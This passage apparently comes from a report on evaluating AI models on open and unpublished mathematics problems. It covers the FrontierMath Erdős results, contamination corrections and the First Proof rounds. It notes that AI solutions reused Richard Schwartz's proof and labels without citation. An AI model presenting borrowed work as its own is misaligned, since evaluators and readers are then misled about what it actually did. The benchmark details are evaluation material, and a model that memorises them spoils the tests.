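| **Web on** | The model can search old pages with status information removed | The model can search the same pages with the status visible, and the prompt says that the problem is open |

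The evaluator should use problems that people solved after the models' training cutoffs, with frozen retrieval so that the models cannot find the proofs. The evaluator can then truthfully describe the same problem as open or solved. For a problem solved in July 2026, one prompt could say "open as of January 2026" and another "solved in 2026", without giving the direction of the answer. The "solved" prompt would be an extra condition to test whether knowing that a solution exists makes a model work longer.

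If telling models that a problem is open makes them stop early, they should work for less time in the right-hand column, with or without web access. If searching distracts them, they should do worse in the bottom row, where they have web access, even when the problem's status is hidden. A model that stops early on any hard task should do so in all four conditions.

A model that recognises the problem could also stop in all four. The evaluator could test for recognition by asking the model, in a separate session, whether it knows the problem and what status it remembers. Comparing familiar problems with obscure ones of similar difficulty would show whether recognition matters, though difficulty is hard to match when no model solves most of the problems.

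Each condition needs two kinds of session. In the first, agents may stop whenever they choose, so the evaluator can measure how long they work and read their reasons for stopping. In the second, the harness restarts them until they have all used the same working time, so the evaluator can see whether a difference in scores remains. The restart message must be identical in every condition and must not mention whether the problem is open. Working time should exclude time spent waiting for search results, or models with web access will have less time for the mathematics.

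The problems must not be too hard, because a drop from a low success rate takes many attempts to detect. If 30% of attempts succeed with the status hidden and 20% with it stated, the evaluator needs about 290 independent attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 5% closed-book success rate that Yao and colleagues found, detecting a fall to 2.5% would take about 900 attempts per condition. Detecting a difference in working time takes far fewer attempts, because even a failed attempt shows when the model stopped.

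## Choosing problems with no published answer

A model cannot retrieve a solution that nobody has published, whatever access it has. An evaluator can therefore choose open conjectures, or results that mathematicians have proved but not yet shared, instead of blocking sites or reading logs.

This protection ends for models with web access as soon as somebody posts a solution, since they can retrieve it. Models without web access can't, but later ones may have learned the solution in training.

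### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom had criticised the use of his problem list as a benchmark for AI progress, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of the problems AI systems solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark he created with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, Bloom tried to pick the hardest and most interesting problems in advance.

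In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He included only conjectures whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by then, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The selection reflects his own interests. For example, seven of the conjectures are about Sidon sets, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single new insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise them.

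The 68 conjectures cover only 65 problems, partly because the Hadwiger–Nelson problem appears three times. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A Lean task needs a statement to prove or disprove, so each possible answer is a separate conjecture. A model that proved one could immediately disprove the other two, scoring three points for one discovery.

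Google DeepMind's collection supplied 50 of the Lean statements. Epoch AI used an AI pipeline to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Each model gets one offline attempt per conjecture, within the $300 and 72-hour limits described earlier. It can consult the same library of papers as in the OEIS experiment.

In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, the conjecture about infinite graphs. It also proved problem 126, which took 16 hours and cost $247. Problem 126 concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers. The proof shows that as the set grows, the number of different primes must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the logarithm of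 the set's size.

The difference between two successes and none is small. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero on 68 conjectures about one time in eight, so the single attempts alone do not show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models.

### Attempts outside the benchmark run

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts at the same conjectures. The table shows every success, including those from the benchmark run.

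| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra therefore solved five conjectures at least once, but its benchmark score is still two. The extra attempts had larger budgets and varying agent set-ups, and the number of attempts varied by conjecture. The other four models had only one attempt each at $300, so comparing their scores with GPT-6 Astra's five would be unfair.

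The model solved problems 74 and 126 on every repeated attempt, so the two counted successes were not luck. Every success on the other three conjectures cost more than $300, so repeating the standard attempt might not have added any of them to the score. The model's 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

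Problem 1 is a special case because one of its two disproofs came from the benchmark run itself. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be less than any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ.

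That disproof cost $405, although the limit was $300. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness calculated the model's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and removed problem 1 from the score. The correction is imperfect because the budget tool showed about $140 still available when the model had really spent $300, and the model might have worked differently with the true figure.

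### Solutions published since August

By 29 October 2026, about two months after the benchmark's launch, 17 of its 68 conjectures had solutions. GPT-6 Astra had solved five of them for Epoch AI, and others had settled the other 12. If others continued at that pace, half of the 68 would have solutions about five months after launch. But the pace is unlikely to be steady, because many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

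Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute on average.

These details do not establish whether the model could search the web or run code, which makes it harder to tell how many of the results are discoveries. In the Aletheia study, at least nine of 700 problems listed as open already had a full or partial solution. If the same share applied to OpenAI's 4,000 problems, about 50 would have had one, and a model with web access might have found some of them. The risk is probably lower for Bloom's 68 conjectures, because mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades.

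A panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI asked AI labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A description of the model's tools and web access would be just as useful. The panel also asked labs to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, which outsiders cannot test.

Running the 68 conjectures with web access now partly tests retrieval. The benchmark's web page lists the solved problems, with links to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs. It also links to the Lean proofs and transcripts Epoch AI has published for its own solutions. A model that recognised the benchmark and searched for its name could find all of these in one place.

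Epoch AI runs its tests offline, so the models cannot open that page. But it expects the solutions to reach training data eventually and plans to monitor how much of a problem this becomes. No model it had tested by late October has a published training cutoff late enough to include any of the solutions.

### Dropping problems solved before the training cutoff

Evaluators usually correct for training contamination by dropping every problem solved before the model's training cutoff. A future model with a November 2026 cutoff may have learned solutions to all 17 of the solved conjectures, so the evaluator would test it on the other 51. Adamczewski and Bloom propose comparing all models on this smaller set.

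This makes the test fair for the new model but not for the older ones. Both conjectures GPT-6 Astra solved in the benchmark run are among the 17, so it scores zero on the remaining 51. Every other earlier model must also score zero, because the evaluator dropped every conjecture that anyone had solved. If the new model solved one of the 51, it would appear to have overtaken GPT-6 Astra even if it were no better. A fairer comparison would give both models new problems, chosen without knowing which ones either model could solve.

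The dropped conjectures are still useful. If a later model fails on a conjecture that an earlier one solved, even though it may have seen the solution in training, Epoch AI would take this as evidence that the later model is weaker at mathematics. A success would be much harder to interpret, because the model might have recalled the solution.

A cutoff also works only if the evaluator knows when the first solution existed. An AI developer may have a solution well before the public does. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company tests its models on open research problems during development, and it discovered the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. In principle, a developer could train its next model on such a proof before publishing the proof. The publication date would then fall after the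 new model's cutoff, even though the model had already learned the proof.

### Dropping problems that the developer's own AI solved

Yao and colleagues therefore make a second correction by dropping any problem for which an AI system from the same developer supplied the key mathematics, because they think a later model has in effect seen the solution. They do not show that any developer trained a model on such proofs, so this is a precaution.

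Erdős problem 1, one of the 40 solved problems in the test, shows why the date alone may not be enough. Its solution appeared after the June cutoff of both GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so by date both models could attempt it without having seen the answer. But GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model, so the second correction removes the problem for GPT-6.1-sol and keeps it for Claude.

The corrections remove many problems because AI systems have produced so many of the recent solutions. Yao and colleagues found that AI had supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in their full benchmark. OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of the 55, Anthropic's to five, Google's to four and Harmonic's to three, with some solutions crediting more than one developer. AI's share rose from 41% of solutions in the first half of 2026 (14 of 34) to 54% from July to September (41 of 76).

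For the 40-problem test, the calculation for a model with a cutoff of 30 June goes like this:

1. Eight of the 40 problems have solutions from before the cutoff, which leaves 32.
2. OpenAI's models solved 17 of those 32, so an OpenAI model has 15 problems left.
3. Anthropic's models solved two of the 32, so an Anthropic model has 30 left.

A later cutoff removes more problems. The table gives the closed-book results from the version of the experiment in which the harness restarted agents that stopped early.

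| Model | Cutoff used | Solved, all 40 problems | Problems left after both corrections | Solved among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | June 2026 | 7 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-6-luna | June 2026 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | June 2026 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

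On a test made up of problems that people and AI systems had solved that same year, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's corrected score is based on only five problems. The model solved one of them, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, so we can infer almost nothing about the model from that score.

The corrected scores are also hard to compare because each developer's models are scored on a different set of problems. GPT-6.1-sol's success rate rises from 18% to 27% after the corrections, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's stays at 10%. Part of this difference probably comes from the three problems with short human solutions, which account for most of the models' closed-book successes. All three remain for both models, but they make up a fifth of GPT-6.1-sol's problems and only a tenth of Claude's. An evaluator could compare the two models on the 13 problems that remain for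 both, though that is a very small test.

Dropping the problems that a developer's AI has solved may also remove problems that the developer's newer models could solve without having seen the proof. GPT-6.1-sol solved three of the 25 problems that the corrections removed (12%). If it also solved all three of the easy problems, it solved only one of the other 12 that remained (8%). These similar rates are no sign that it had learned the removed solutions in training, but with so few problems they do not rule it out.

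### First Proof

Evaluators can also use problems whose solutions exist but are not public. First Proof, for example, collects questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research. The organisers therefore know that each problem has a solution and roughly how hard it was to find, which nobody knows about an unsolved conjecture.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to try them. Together, AI systems solved at least six, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. But according to Nature, the team did not officially verify the results, and nobody could independently check whether people had helped the AI systems.

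*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the tests themselves. They asked contributors for problems with a proof of at most eight pages. They also told contributors not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data, because a question typed into an ordinary chatbot could end up in its developer's training data.

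The organisers used such a service to test several models on the candidate problems, with a limit of 30 minutes. They discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a language model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. So an unpublished result can still be easy to derive from the literature. The tested models solved none of the ten problems the organisers kept, so these are probably harder for AI than a typical unpublished result.

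Four systems attempted the ten problems in late May and early June: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA, and at Princeton. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. The organisers let the systems connect to the companies hosting the models and do limited fetching from the internet, such as downloading papers. This access was much less risky than it would be with a solved conjecture, because the proofs were not online.

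The referees passed a solution if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two more received a solution that might work after major revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. One system impressed the referees with a correct proof, different from the authors' own, for a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. No system made substantial progress on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes.

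The key step in a proof may already be published even when the proof itself is kept offline, as one of the solved problems shows. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he asked for a proof of a similar result about bands made of triangles that can change shape. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who did not might need years.

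Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof to the new setting. Several solutions reused his terminology and even his labels without citing his paper, which Abouzaid and colleagues say would count as plagiarism in a human submission. Adapting the proof took real mathematical work, and Schwartz had designed the problem so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. But the solutions are poor evidence that the systems could have found his central idea themselves.

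On 10 June, First Proof's organisers published the problems, the authors' solutions, the AI solutions and the logs. This lets others check the results, but from that day on a model with web access could look up the answers. Each round therefore needs new problems and new refereeing. The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026.

### Whether open conjectures are free of contamination

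*Formal Conjectures*, the paper on Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, argues that no training data can contain a solution to a conjecture while it is open, so the first proof that Lean accepts is an "uncontaminated success signal".

The claim depends on the conjecture really being open. The collection includes a fixed set of 100 statements labelled open. The maintainers have since relabelled 17 of them as solved, and three of those already had solutions in the literature when they were labelled open. At least 3% of the set was therefore never open, and a model could have learned those solutions in training. The maintainers also inspect every proof of an open problem by hand, in case the Lean statement is faulty.

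Even when the label and the statement are correct, the claim covers only complete solutions. The paper acknowledges that models may have seen partial results and informal discussions, and compares this to how human mathematicians work. The comparison is fair for testing whether AI can produce new mathematics, since people also build on earlier work, but it is less helpful for judging how much of the proof the model worked out itself.

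The claim also applies only to the first proof. Once that proof is public, a later model may retrieve it or have learned it in training. The maintainers relabel solved problems in the main collection, but they keep all 100 statements in the fixed set so that people can compare models over time. A future model could score up to 17% on that set by reproducing known solutions. Evaluators need to report which problems already had solutions at the model's cutoff, and to keep the model offline so that it cannot look up newer solutions.
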